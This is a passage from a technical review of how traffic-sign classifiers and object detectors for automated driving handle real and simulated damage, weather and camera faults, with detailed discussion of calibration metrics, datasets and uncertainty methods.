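Records provide the frequencies of rain and darkness but not the appearance of simulated rain. Jöckel and Kläs acknowledged in 2019 that they still had to determine which setting best represents 4 millimetres of rainfall, and to compare how artificial and natural defects affect a network. Where no data existed on the amount of dirt on signs, they relied on expert judgement. If the simulated rain is too light, the limit for the rain leaf will be too low, whatever the confidence level. Simulated rain that is too heavy would make the car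 needlessly cautious.

Groß and colleagues believe that their results apply to natural images because the added defects look realistic and other studies report similar gains from combining outputs. This argument is fairly convincing for majority voting, which needs only some errors that vary between frames, but weaker for the 0.72% limit, which depends on the exact error rate in each group. Their training, calibration and test images all came from the same source photographs and the same software, so the experiment tested the wrapper without distribution shift between calibration and use. A stricter test would calibrate on simulated rain and count errors in real rain.

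Simulation also covers only the defects that someone has programmed. In *Tolerate Failures of the Visual Camera With Robust Image Classifiers*, Atif adds failures of the camera itself by inserting their effects into sign images. Damage to the sign is harder to simulate, because bending a sign or breaking off a corner would require the software to delete part of it and generate a realistic background. Jöckel, Kläs and Martínez-Fernández left this to future work, along with branches that hide part of a sign.

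## Wear and damage in real images of signs and from real cameras

Photographs of worn signs and images from dirty or damaged cameras can show how networks handle real damage, including kinds that are hard to simulate. Such images are scarce, however, and most studies that use them measure accuracy but not the quality of uncertainty estimates.

### How signs deteriorate

Most traffic signs are covered with a retroreflective film, whose tiny glass beads or prisms send light back toward its source. The same damage can look quite different by day, when sunlight illuminates the sign, and at night, when the camera sees mainly the light that the film returns from the car's own headlights.

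| Damage | By day | At night |
|---|---|---|
| Fading | Red turns pink or orange, and symbols lose contrast | Faded red can return more light than before, so white letters on it stand out less |
| Loss of retroreflectivity | May be hard to see | The sign looks dark, or dark in patches |
| Rust | Brown stains cover parts of the symbol | Dark patches appear where rust has destroyed the film |
| Bending | The outline and the symbol look distorted | Parts that tilt away from the car may return less light |
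| Stickers and graffiti | They hide or alter part of the symbol | Most don't retroreflect, so even a white sticker on a white background can look dark |
| Plant cover | Leaves hide part of the sign and cast shadows on it | Leaves also block the headlights |

Zhang, Owor and colleagues (2025) write in *A VLM-Enhanced Framework for Comprehensive Traffic Sign Condition Assessment* that fading and loss of retroreflectivity generally occur together. United States rules set minimum retroreflectivity values in candelas per lux per square metre. On a stop sign, the white must reach 35 and the red 7, and the white must return at least three times as much light as the red. A stop sign with values of 40 for white and 15 for red meets both minimums but fails the contrast rule, because its ratio is only 2.7.

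Zhang and colleagues estimated retroreflectivity with a laser scanner in Columbia, Missouri, and flagged 68 of 462 signs for immediate replacement. One flagged stop sign had faded, but their image model still described its lettering as easy to read. A daytime camera check could therefore pass a sign that is hard to see at night.

The count of 68 is approximate. Zhang and colleagues converted the corrected laser reading ρ into retroreflectivity with the formula −285.9 + 392.3ρ, which gives an impossible negative value for any reading below 0.729. Their three examples of flagged stop signs had readings of 0.326, 0.534 and 0.539. But a second set of thresholds, which they used for other signs, accepts one common grade of red film at readings of 0.705 or above. At 0.705, the formula gives a retroreflectivity of about −9.

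### How few photographs of damaged signs there are

To train the image models, Zhang and colleagues photographed 647 signs without visible damage but only 89 damaged ones. They needed about equal numbers of each, so they added 317 damaged signs from a public dataset and made another 300 by using software to alter pictures of undamaged signs. These altered pictures made up 42% of the 706 damaged examples, and some of the alterations, such as motion blur and raindrops, aren't wear.

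In *Adversarial Wear and Tear*, Irshad, Lee and colleagues (2025) gathered a larger collection of 2,272 images of damaged signs from online sources and public benchmarks. The labels they used only separate damaged signs from undamaged ones, so they can't be used to test whether a network performs worse on signs with rust than on signs with stickers.

*Rethinking Infrastructure Inspection as Image Difference Classification* (2026) introduces a more detailed dataset from National Highways, which runs England's main roads. Each of its 970 image pairs shows an undamaged sign and the same sign at a later inspection. The labels cover eight defects, including ageing, dirt, deformation and vandalism, as well as signs without defects. As in a simulation, researchers can compare the same sign before and after damage, although the light and camera position may differ between the two images. About four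 in ten signs are damaged, but the numbers per category range from 184 detached or insecure sign faces to 20 vandalised ones.

An uncertainty wrapper would need far more examples. The table applies the exact 99.9% limit from the wrapper calculation to a network that reads every sign correctly, assuming one independent photograph per sign.

| Real examples | Number of signs | Lowest possible upper limit on the error rate |
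|---|---|---|
| Vandalised signs, National Highways | 20 | 29% |
| Damaged signs photographed by Zhang and colleagues | 89 | 7.5% |
| Detached or insecure sign faces, National Highways | 184 | 3.7% |

A limit of 1% would require 688 vandalised signs without an error. A developer could reach that number by pooling signs with all kinds of damage, but the limit would then apply only to that mix.

A developer also needs to know how common each kind of damage is. Weather records show how often it rains, but these collections can't show how often signs are worn. Zhang and colleagues covered only one city, and the mix of damaged and undamaged signs in a training set usually reflects what its developers needed.

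### How well networks read damaged and hidden signs

The clearest measurements are of signs partly hidden by plants, billboards or other objects. *Training A Neural Network For Partially Occluded Road Sign Identification* (Gimaletdinova, Akpaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes 5,746 photographs that volunteers took of 26 kinds of sign in real streets. The experiments used 12 of these kinds and added images from an open dataset.

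YOLO11x, a network trained on 11,000 images of fully visible signs, classified 95% of visible signs correctly but only 64% of partly hidden ones. It did worst when more than 50% to 60% of the sign was hidden. Two other networks scored 56% and 52% on hidden signs, but the training method may explain part of their failure. Networks of the same types reached only 51% and 52% in another experiment in the same study, in which most of the layers stayed fixed during training.

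Training on real photographs of both visible and hidden signs worked much better. A small network reached 96% accuracy, and VGG16, a larger pretrained network, reached 99%. Accuracy may be lower in a car, because the smallest photographs were about 475 by 442 pixels, while the smallest images in the German benchmark are about 25 pixels wide. Gimaletdinova and colleagues also don't say how many photographs they used for testing, or whether photographs of the same physical sign could appear in both training and test data.

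Accuracy seems to fall less on signs with ordinary wear than on signs covered by plants. A network that Irshad and colleagues trained without artificial damage correctly classified 90.1% of real damaged signs. The two experiments can't establish that wear is less dangerous than plant cover, because they used different signs, networks and degrees of damage. A few kinds of damage can also cause most of the errors without this being visible in an average over many kinds.

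### New regions and rare signs

Even an undamaged sign can differ from the training data if it comes from another country or is very rare. The TS-1M dataset in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* contains 1,267,558 images in 454 categories, with 1,033,947 images for training and 233,611 for testing. Altered copies increased the number of images by about 30%, so roughly 975,000 are originals.

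They tested transfer on ten public datasets, one at a time. When a dataset came from a single country, they trained without any images from its region. For the one global dataset, they left out only that dataset. The table gives the accuracy of four of the 19 models they tested. ResNet50 and ConvNeXt are standard convolutional networks, and MobileNetV3 is a small one for devices with little computing power. OpenAI pretrained CLIP to match images with captions from the web.

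| Model | Whole test set | Held-out datasets, average | Rare signs | Small images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 92.60% | 89.00% | 83.81% | 87.68% |
| MobileNetV3 | 92.65% | 88.95% | 80.90% | 87.89% |
| ConvNeXt | 94.28% | 91.42% | 87.84% | 90.88% |
| CLIP | 95.33% | 93.51% | 92.91% | 93.13% |

Rare signs are those with fewer than 40 test images, which means fewer than about 180 training images. ResNet50 and MobileNetV3 perform almost identically on the whole test set, but MobileNetV3 makes about a fifth more errors on rare signs. A developer of a small network for a car who looks only at overall accuracy could therefore miss this weakness. The small images measure less than 30 by 30 pixels, as images of distant signs often do. TS-1M has no separate test for damaged signs.

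The average for the held-out datasets also hides large differences. ResNet50 reached 94.88% on German signs but only 84.61% on Polish ones. On the Polish signs, CLIP reached 97.19% and LLaVA, which uses a CLIP image encoder, reached 95.72%, while no other model exceeded 89%. Pretraining may have given CLIP a broad knowledge of signs, but the web images used for pretraining could also have included pictures from these public datasets, so the Polish signs may not have been entirely new to it.

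The results on German signs are better than an earlier experiment would suggest. In *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany*, Maletzky, Thumfart and Wruß (2021) generated 756,000 images with the same backgrounds and artificial corruptions, varying only the pictogram designs. Their models performed poorly on designs they had not been trained on, although a person who knows Austrian signs can easily understand the German ones. Variety in the training data probably explains much of the difference, since each of these models was trained on a single set of designs, while the TS-1M models were trained on signs from many countries. The images in the 2021 experiment were also deliberately difficult.

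### What happens to cameras

A car's front camera usually sits behind the windscreen, while its surround-view cameras are directly exposed to the weather, as *WoodScape* (2019) explains. *SoildNet* (2019) lists snow, raindrops, fog, mud, grass, oil, dust and sand as causes of degraded images.

Mud on the lens blocks light. By day it produces a dark or brown patch with soft edges, because the camera is focused on the road rather than the lens. At night the patch may be hard to tell from an unlit part of the road. Water drops let light through but bend it, so they distort and blur what lies behind them, and at night they spread other cars' headlights into bright spots. Ice can both block and bend light. Condensation lowers the contrast of the whole image, and wipers and water jets can't reach it when it forms inside the housing.

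*Surround-View Cameras based Holistic Visual Perception for Automated Driving* (2022) distinguishes static soiling, such as dried mud, from dynamic soiling, such as water and foam. A majority vote over several frames works better for moving drops than for dried mud, because the mud stays in one place.

A misaligned camera still produces sharp images, so the fault would hardly affect a sign classifier or an image-quality check. But if a knock turned the camera by half a degree, the car would place a pedestrian 50 metres away about 44 centimetres to the side of their true position.

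Scratches scatter light, which may cause only a slight haze by day but can produce streaks around lamps at night. Defects in the image sensor include dead pixels and banding, which adds stripes to the picture. *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020) simulated these two defects along with broken lenses, dirt, condensation and ice. It measured detectors by average precision, which summarises how many objects a detector finds and how many of its boxes are false alarms. In its tests of lens failures with a single camera, average precision fell from 87% to 60% for the least affected detector and from 89% to 57% for the most affected.

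### Datasets and detectors for dirty lenses

Cars can remove some dirt automatically. The system described in *SoildNet* sprays warm water on the lens from a tank that the owner must refill. It needs a detector to decide when to spray, and *SoilingNet* (2019) was the first paper to define this detection task for cars.

WoodScape, a public dataset from surround-view cameras, includes about 5,000 images in which people outlined the soiled regions. It separates opaque soiling, typically mud and dust, from transparent soiling, typically water and ice. This distinction isn't always clear, because water often produces opaque regions too.

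The simplest detector reports only which kinds of soiling an image contains. *TiledSoilingNet* (2020) divides the image into tiles and estimates how much of each tile is covered. This takes less computation than segmentation, which classifies every pixel. *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Beránek, Diviš and Gruber, 2025) compared the tile approach with several segmentation methods and found that segmentation performed better.

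Beránek and colleagues also found imprecise outlines in WoodScape and data leakage, where information from the test images had reached the training images. In driving data this often happens when nearly identical video frames are in both sets. A detector can then score well by recognising a stain it has already seen. They selected a much smaller subset to address both problems and reached comparable results with much less training time. Scores on the original dataset probably overstate how well a detector would work on a new car with new dirt, so comparing methods is more informative than any single score.

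A map of the dirt is also more useful for estimating uncertainty than the total amount, because many stains do not cover the sign. With a segmentation map, a wrapper could use the share of dirt inside the box around each sign as a quality factor.

### Scratched and aged lenses

Measurements on lenses that have scratched or aged in everyday use are scarce. *VALISENS* (2025), which describes a system of connected sensors for automated driving, reports initial experiments on accelerated ageing. The cameras went through repeated heating and cooling according to LV 124, a test standard of German carmakers, and showed no significant gradual loss of sharpness or geometric calibration.

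This is reassuring about temperature, but heating and cooling don't reproduce the wear from years of sand, stone chips and cleaning. *Occluded nuScenes* (2025) attributes scratches to storm debris and long exposure to extreme temperatures, both of which can damage the lens coating.

The *VALISENS* project also tested a detector on a testbed. As the cameras' condition worsened, the detector's mean average precision (the precision figure averaged over all object classes) fell from 0.65 to 0.54 and then to 0.28. The project trained its fault detector on physically induced faults and recordings from reliability tests, not only on scratches added by software. But faults that engineers create in a laboratory may differ from those that develop over ten years on the road.

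### How closely simulated damage resembles real damage

Most tests of scratches therefore simulate the scratches in software. *Occluded nuScenes* overlays scratch patterns from public sources on clean driving images, using the same opacity formula that Jöckel and colleagues used for dirt. The resulting scratches are thin lines that leave most of the scene visible. But a scratch on a real lens would usually be out of focus, and its effect would depend on where the lights in the scene are. A fixed overlay cannot reproduce the streaks that appear when a car with bright headlights approaches.

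Irshad and colleagues measured the realism of simulated sign damage. They trained a generative network on their photographs of damaged and undamaged signs, and it learned to add cracks, dirt, fading and corrosion to pictures of clean signs. To compare the results with real damage, they used the Fréchet distance between the features that CLIP extracts from two sets of images. If the features of the real images have mean $\mu_r$ and covariance $\Sigma_r$, and those of the generated images have mean $\mu_g$ and covariance $\Sigma_g$, the distance is

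$$F = \lVert \mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

The first term compares the average images and the second compares how much the images vary. With a single feature, *F* is the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. *F* is zero if the means and covariances match.

| Simulated images | Distance to real damaged signs in their own collection | Distance to real damaged signs in an external set |
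|---|---|---|
| Generated wear | 25.46 | 71.64 |
| Colour changes only | 37.01 | 89.34 |

Generated wear was closer to real damage than colour changes alone, but its distance almost tripled on the external set, from 25.46 to 71.64. If both comparisons used the same generated images, part of this increase must come from differences between the two real collections. The square root of *F* obeys the triangle inequality, so the real collections would then be at least (√71.64 − √25.46)² ≈ 12 apart. Without a direct measurement of that distance, it is hard to say how much of the 71.64 reflects poor simulation.

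All four measured values lie below their 95% confidence intervals. For generated wear and the first collection, for example, the measured value is 25.46 and the interval runs from 26.27 to 27.89. Irshad and colleagues calculated the intervals by repeatedly resampling the images. Each resample contains fewer different images than the original set, and *F* tends to rise when there are fewer. The ranking is probably sound, but distances from studies with different numbers of images can't be compared directly.

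People also found the generated signs fairly realistic. Thirty-two participants gave them an average of 3.66 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 4.17 for real signs.

However, a small distance between the distributions of simulated and real images, or a high rating for realism, doesn't establish that a network makes the same errors on simulated and real damage. A simulated image may look convincing but lack the detail that misleads a network. Conversely, *Fractured Glass, Failing Cameras* (2024) found that simulated and real images from broken lenses had different distributions but could cause the same kinds of problems for an object detector.

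A more direct test is to train on simulated damage and count errors on real damage. Gimaletdinova and colleagues trained networks on visible signs that they had covered with squares, stripes and other shapes. The networks were 55% to 82% accurate on signs partly hidden by real objects. Irshad and colleagues found that adding standard artificial corruptions to the training images raised accuracy on real damaged signs from 90.1% to 93.4%, and adding generated wear raised it to 95.4%. Generated wear thus removed more than half of the errors, so it is useful for training, though not necessarily for calibrating a wrapper.

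### Calibration behind a windscreen

The studies that measure uncertainty as well as accuracy are about windscreens. Even a clean, undamaged windscreen bends light slightly if it is curved, and can blur the picture. *Sensitivity analysis of AI-based algorithms for autonomous driving on optical wavefront aberrations* (2023) examined how such distortions affect a segmentation network. With ideal optics, the network already had a mean expected calibration error of 15.6%. As the distortion increased, the network's accuracy fell more than its average confidence did, so it became increasingly overconfident. Blur lowered confidence mainly at the borders between objects.

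*Optical aberrations in autonomous driving* (2024) proposes using the windscreen's optical properties to adjust the network's confidence. Zernike coefficients describe the windscreen's distortion as a list of numbers for effects such as defocus and astigmatism. Giving these coefficients to the calibration step significantly reduced the calibration error under distortion. They work much like a wrapper's quality factors. A factory could measure them for each windscreen, but a stone chip or a replacement windscreen would make the stored values wrong.

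Comparable measurements for worn signs are missing. Gimaletdinova and colleagues, Irshad and colleagues and the TS-1M benchmark report no calibration error or Brier score, while the study by Zhang and colleagues and the one on the National Highways images assess the sign's condition instead of a classifier's errors. It is therefore unclear whether the network with 64% accuracy on partly hidden signs also became less confident about them or kept its confidence at around 95%. Researchers could find out by running a classifier on the photographs Gimaletdinova and colleagues published and recording its confidence scores along with its errors. Doing the same with the National Highways pairs would also show whether the estimated probability of error rises when the same sign deteriorates.

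## Experiments on object detection and segmentation under shift

A traffic sign classifier gives one answer per image, so researchers can count the wrong answers. For object detection and segmentation, where models predict boxes and pixel labels, they first have to define what counts as an error. Their definitions differ, and the same detector can look well calibrated under one definition and badly calibrated under another.

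### When a box counts as correct

To score a detector, researchers match its boxes to the labelled objects in each image. For 2D boxes, they usually measure the fit by intersection over union (IoU), the area the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A box commonly counts as correct if its class is right and its IoU is at least 0.5. Unmatched objects count as misses, and unmatched boxes count as false alarms.

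If a predicted box has the right size but is shifted *s* pixels sideways from an object *w* pixels wide, the IoU is (*w* − *s*)/(*w* + *s*). A 15-pixel shift gives 0.78 for a car 120 pixels wide but only 0.45 for a pedestrian 40 pixels wide. The car's box counts as correct, while the pedestrian counts as missed and the box as a false alarm. In 3D the overlap shrinks faster, and nuScenes, a dataset of street scenes from Boston and Singapore, matches boxes by the distance between their centres instead.

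Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of objects that the detector finds. The usual summary of accuracy, mAP50, is the mean average precision at a minimum IoU of 0.5. It covers all score thresholds, so a developer can't use it to work out how many pedestrians a car would miss at the threshold it uses.

### Measuring calibration for boxes and pixels

The detection version of the expected calibration error (D-ECE) compares the average score $\bar s_b$ of the boxes in each bin with their precision $\pi_b$:

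$$\text{D-ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert \bar s_b - \pi_b\rvert$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of boxes in bin *b* and *n* is the total. D-ECE takes false alarms into account but not missed objects, so a detector that finds only one pedestrian in ten can still have a D-ECE of zero.

LaECE, a location-aware version of D-ECE, replaces precision with the average quality of the boxes' positions. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026), a study of 3D detection, gives a matched box a quality of 1 minus its centre error divided by 2 metres, and a false alarm a quality of 0. Suppose 100 boxes have a score of 0.9, and 90 of them are correct but have centres half a metre off. The D-ECE is zero. The average quality is 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675, so the LaECE is 0.225, even though 0.9 is exactly the probability that an object is there.

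Some detectors also state a standard deviation for each coordinate of a box. From this one can calculate an interval for any stated coverage *p* and count the share $\hat\pi(p)$ of true coordinates inside it. The miscalibration area is the average gap:

$$\text{MCA} = \int_0^1 \lvert \hat\pi(p) - p\rvert\,dp$$

If the errors follow a normal distribution and the stated standard deviation is half the true one, the 95% intervals contain only 67% of the true coordinates, and the area is about 0.20 (the worst possible value is 0.5). This measure uses only matched boxes, so it doesn't account for missed objects or false alarms.

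For segmentation, researchers calculate the expected calibration error over pixels, most of which show road, buildings or sky. A pedestrian of 40 by 100 pixels fills about 0.2% of a 1,920 by 1,080 frame, so if a network labels the whole pedestrian as road with full confidence, the calibration error rises by at most 0.2 percentage points. By contrast, the mean IoU, an accuracy measure, gives rare classes the same weight as common ones because it compares predicted and true areas for each class and then averages over classes.

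### How the score threshold changes the result

Detectors produce many boxes with very low scores, which the software later discards. Suppose a detector produces 10,000 boxes on a test set.

| Boxes | Number | Average score | Precision | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score below 0.3 | 9,000 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Score above 0.3 | 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

With each row as one bin, the D-ECE over all boxes is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.029. If the vehicle ignores boxes with confidence below 0.3, the relevant error is 0.20, about seven times as high.

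Taylor and colleagues cite two earlier studies of this problem. Oksuz, Joy and Dokania argued in 2023 that researchers should judge a detector at its operating threshold. In 2024, Kuzucu and colleagues showed that common protocols measure accuracy and calibration on different sets of boxes. Beemelmanns and colleagues average their results over twelve thresholds from 0.05 to 0.60, which makes the comparison less dependent on any one threshold. However, a car would use only one, and the detector's error at that threshold could be higher or lower than the average.

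### Detectors trained on clear days

The test conditions in these experiments are partly real and partly simulated.

| Dataset | Content | Bad weather |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Street scenes in fog, rain, snow and at night | Real |
| DAWN | 1,027 traffic photographs in fog, rain, snow and sand | Real |
| BDD100K | 100,000 images from the United States, by day and night | Real |
| Foggy Cityscapes and RainCityscapes | Street scenes, mostly from German cities | Added by software |
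| MultiCorrupt | nuScenes scenes with ten kinds of corruption at three levels | Added by software |

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K and tested them on 3,134 ACDC images without adaptation. Three of the detectors belong to the fast YOLO family. The other two are Faster R-CNN, which proposes regions and then classifies them, and DETR, which uses a transformer.

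| Detector | mAP50, clear | mAP50, night | Calibration error, clear | Calibration error, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.602 | 0.256 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| YOLOv8m | 0.670 | 0.316 | 0.020 | 0.014 |
| YOLO11m | 0.682 | 0.317 | 0.021 | 0.014 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.559 | 0.278 | 0.202 | 0.256 |
| DETR | 0.280 | 0.104 | 0.438 | 0.579 |

mAP50 fell by 50–63% at night, 19–35% in rain, and 16–24% in snow, but by no more than 3% in fog.

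The result for fog may be too optimistic because the foggy scenes were emptier. The foggy ACDC images contain about four labelled cars each, compared with eleven in the clear BDD100K test images. The cameras and places also differ. ACDC pairs its bad-weather images with pictures of the same places in good conditions, and testing on those as well would have separated the effect of the weather from these other differences.

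The drop in mAP50 at night depends heavily on a few buses and trucks. mAP50 gives all four classes equal weight, but the night images contain only 57 buses and 22 trucks, compared with 2,000 cars and 829 people. For YOLO11m, it fell by 54% over all four classes but by 27% over cars and people alone, so the 54% figure doesn't reliably indicate how many more pedestrians a car would miss.

At night, YOLO11m's recall for people fell from 0.55 to 0.36, so it missed 64% of them instead of 45%. Its precision barely changed, going from 0.75 to 0.74. Oksuz and colleagues found a similar pattern on BDD100K images. According to Taylor and colleagues, a variant of Faster R-CNN missed 58% of objects at its operating threshold, while only 13% of its boxes were false alarms. Better calibrated scores wouldn't help a car in either case, because most of the errors are missed objects, which have no score.

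Mahin and colleagues conclude that the YOLO detectors have the most reliable confidence scores. That conclusion is doubtful because they don't state which boxes they included in the calibration error. When Taylor and colleagues kept every box scoring above 0.001, a larger YOLO model produced about 153 boxes per BDD100K frame. The clear training images used by Mahin and colleagues contain only about 13 labelled objects each. If their calibration error covers all boxes, those with scores near zero dominate it, as in the worked example. This could also explain why the YOLO detectors' calibration error was lower at night than by day.

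The increase for DETR, from 0.438 to 0.579, is more convincing evidence of worse calibration because both values come from the same detector. However, DETR was already inaccurate on clear images. Mahin and colleagues trained all five detectors for 100 epochs at the same learning rate, which may not have suited DETR, and used only one random seed.

### A different threshold for each kind of weather

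When a detector misses more objects, a developer can lower its score threshold. In the experiment described earlier, Taylor and colleagues adjusted the threshold of YOLOv8x this way, without retraining the model, to limit missed objects to 20%. On DAWN, a single threshold for all weather missed 25.1% of objects in fog and exceeded the limit in 98% of 200 random splits of the data. Separate thresholds kept misses between 18.8% and 19.4% in every condition, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image.

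Detection was much harder at night, when a score threshold calibrated on clear days in BDD100K missed 28% to 36% of objects. A separate threshold for night brought misses back within the limit, but caused 43 to 117 false alarms per image. No threshold could have met a much stricter limit, because 11% to 18% of objects had no matching box even at a score of 0.001. The vehicle also has to recognise the weather to choose the threshold, and the camera-based methods that Taylor and colleagues tried could not reliably identify fog.

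Taylor and colleagues therefore propose setting a price for misses instead of a limit. Let λ be the number of false alarms a developer would accept to avoid one miss, and let *p* be the probability that a box contains a real object. Keeping the box costs 1 − *p* false alarms on average, and discarding it costs λ*p*. The software should keep the box if

$$1-p \le \lambda p \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p \ge \frac{1}{1+\lambda}$$

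For λ = 10, it keeps every box with a probability *p* of at least 9.1%. A separate model estimates *p* from the box's score, position, overlap with other boxes and the detector's internal values. Taylor and colleagues fitted this model on 21,831 BDD100K frames.

On other BDD100K images, the estimates had an expected calibration error of only 0.11 percentage points, although low-probability boxes probably dominate this average too. The error in DAWN fog is more informative. There, 17% of the boxes with an estimated probability near 9.1% were real, so the model was underconfident about them and the rule would discard boxes worth keeping. Underconfidence is less usual under shift than overconfidence, but it is just as dangerous for a pedestrian whose box is discarded.

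When misses carried a fixed penalty instead of a fixed limit, separate thresholds for each kind of weather brought no clear benefit. Their total penalty was 0.98 to 1.03 times that of a single threshold. This differs from the result with a limit because a limit on misses forces the threshold down in bad conditions, however many false alarms result. With a fixed penalty, lowering the threshold stops being worthwhile once the additional boxes are mostly false. These are interim results from before the method's main evaluation.

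### Why ensembles and dropout did worse than a plain detector

The image classifier tests described earlier mostly favoured ensembles under shift. In his diploma thesis at TU Wien, *Increasing Trustworthiness of Edge AI by Adding Uncertainty Estimation to Object Detection*, Hofstätter (2025) found the opposite for YOLO11n, a small detector. He fine-tuned it on Cityscapes or KITTI, both recorded mostly in good weather, and tested it on Foggy Cityscapes, RainCityscapes, BDD100K and nuImages, a collection related to nuScenes.

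He compared four uncertainty estimates. The first, the baseline, was 1 minus the highest class score. The second used an ensemble of three classification heads, the final parts of the network, which produce class scores. The third, Monte Carlo dropout, ran a single head 15 times. The fourth added an evidential output.

Precision, recall and mAP50 were nearly the same for all four methods. According to *Final Evaluation and Conclusion* (2025), Hofstätter's summary for netidee, which funded the work, the baseline separated correct from incorrect boxes best on every measure. The evidential method came close, while the ensemble and dropout were clearly worse. On an ordinary processor, the baseline handled about 21 frames a second, the evidential method 19, the ensemble 16 and dropout fewer than seven.

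The experiment is useful for developers with little computing power, but it doesn't show that deep ensembles fail under shift. The three heads shared a frozen network, so they all received the same features. If fog removes a pedestrian from those features, none of the heads can detect the pedestrian, so their predictions won't differ over it. Separately trained networks may process the foggy image differently.

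The methods also used different formulas for uncertainty. YOLO11 calculates each class score separately with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + exp(−*z*)), so all scores can be low when a box contains only background. The baseline uses these scores, whereas for the ensemble and dropout, Hofstätter applied softmax to the logits, averaged the results and calculated their entropy. For a box with a logit of 2 for "person" and −6 for each of the other 79 classes, the baseline uncertainty is 0.12. Lowering every logit by 4 raises it to 0.88 but leaves the softmax scores and their entropy unchanged. The entropy therefore omits some of the information that separates real objects from background. Applying the baseline's formula to the averaged sigmoid scores would have shown how much of the difference came from the ensemble itself.

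His measures of uncertainty also depend only on how well the estimates rank the boxes. The AUROC, for example, is the probability that a random correct box has lower uncertainty than a random incorrect one. Halving every uncertainty estimate leaves the AUROC unchanged, even if the halved values are dangerously low. The baseline ranked the boxes best, but it may still be badly calibrated.

Beemelmanns and colleagues found no benefit from using an ensemble of six separately trained detectors. On familiar nuScenes scenes, the ensemble of camera-based detectors had a D-ECE of 9.1% and a mean average precision of 33.2%, compared with 8.6% and 38.3% for a single detector. Dropout also did slightly worse than the single detector. They attribute these results to the way the software groups boxes from different members before averaging them. In crowded scenes, it merged boxes around neighbouring objects,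 such as closely spaced traffic cones.

The ensemble's uncertainty estimates for box position were much worse than its scores. Its miscalibration area for box centres was 0.289, compared with 0.044 for a single detector trained to predict its own variances. If the errors are roughly normal and the ensemble underestimates its uncertainty, 0.289 corresponds to standard deviations nearly three times too small. An ensemble can underestimate uncertainty because its members can agree closely on a wrong position. In a 2024 study by Timans and colleagues, summarised by Taylor and colleagues, a deep ensemble's intervals contained the true box only 21% of the time, against a target of 90%.

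Other designs may avoid some of these problems. *GroupEnsemble* (2026) reports that a low-compute ensemble for DETR-type detectors performed about as well as dropout on three datasets, and that combining the two beat deep ensembles on some measures. *Ev-YOLO* (2026) extends evidential learning from class scores to box positions. On the driving datasets KITTI, nuScenes and MUSES, its position uncertainty separated correct from incorrect boxes, and the separation improved as the shift increased. This result again concerns how well the estimates rank boxes, so a developer would still have to convert them into calibrated probabilities.

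### Using feature density to recalibrate 3D detections

*Query2Uncertainty* applies density-aware calibration, described earlier for image classifiers, to the scores and variances of a single detector. The detector starts with 900 queries, each a list of 256 numbers, and refines them until each query describes a possible object. Beemelmanns and colleagues collected the queries that matched real objects in the training data and fitted a model of how densely those queries lie around any point.

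In the simplest version, this density adjusts the temperature for each object:

$$T(q) = T\,\bigl[1 + \gamma \tanh\bigl(s\,d(q)\bigr)\bigr]$$

Here *d(q)* is the number of standard deviations by which the query's log-density differs from the average in the calibration data, *s* is a fitted sensitivity, and γ limits the change. For example, with *T* = 1.5 and γ = 0.2, the temperature stays between 1.2 and 1.8. The same idea works with Platt scaling, which scales and shifts the logits, and with isotonic regression, which fits a step function from scores to observed precision.

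Beemelmanns and colleagues tested it on PETR, which uses six cameras, and on a detector that uses laser scans. They calibrated on 40% of the nuScenes validation data and tested on the other 60%, then on MultiCorrupt. In a separate experiment, they trained and calibrated PETR on scenes from Boston and tested it on scenes from Singapore. The table gives PETR's D-ECE with each class calibrated separately.

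| Calibration | Familiar scenes | MultiCorrupt | Boston to Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6% | 13.0% | 10.1% |
| Temperature scaling | 5.3% | 10.3% | 8.5% |
| Platt scaling | 4.0% | 8.0% | 6.3% |
| Isotonic regression | 3.0% | 7.4% | 5.1% |
| Isotonic regression with density | 3.0% | 7.2% | 3.6% |

Density reduced the error of isotonic regression by 29% in Singapore but by only 3% on the corrupted images. One possible reason is that the method treats all densities below a fixed minimum alike, so it cannot respond more strongly to extreme than to moderate corruption.

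Calibrating each class separately made a much larger difference on MultiCorrupt. The error was 13.0% without calibration, 12.0% with a single isotonic regression for all ten classes, and 7.4% with a separate regression for each class. The measure favours separate regressions because it weights all classes equally, whereas a single regression mostly fits cars and other common objects. Ordinary calibration on familiar data can therefore carry over to corrupted images better than one might expect. Kuzucu and colleagues similarly found that isotonic regression cut a location-aware calibration error from 18.5% to 10.0% on Foggy Cityscapes, although recalibrating the scores could not restore the accuracy the detector lost in fog.

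For position uncertainty, by contrast, density-aware calibration gave a miscalibration area for box centres of 1.5% on familiar scenes, 3.5% on MultiCorrupt and 8.4% in Singapore. Ordinary temperature scaling gave almost the same result in Singapore, 8.6%. These figures suggest that estimates of position error can transfer poorly between cities, although Beemelmanns and colleagues consider geometry relatively stable from one city to another. Training on Boston alone also gave the detector fewer examples, which may explain part of the difference.

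On familiar scenes, PETR's LaECE stayed above 22% under every method, while the best result for the laser-based detector was 8.8%. Cameras do not measure distance directly, so a PETR box may be close enough to count as correct but still have a large position error. A score that equals the probability of a match cannot also equal the average quality of the position, so a planner would need separate numbers for the two.

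The density model added about 9 milliseconds for 300 queries on a powerful graphics processor. A simpler model took 0.6 milliseconds, but its D-ECE on MultiCorrupt was 7.43%, hardly lower than the 7.45% for isotonic regression without density.

### Segmentation in unfamiliar streets

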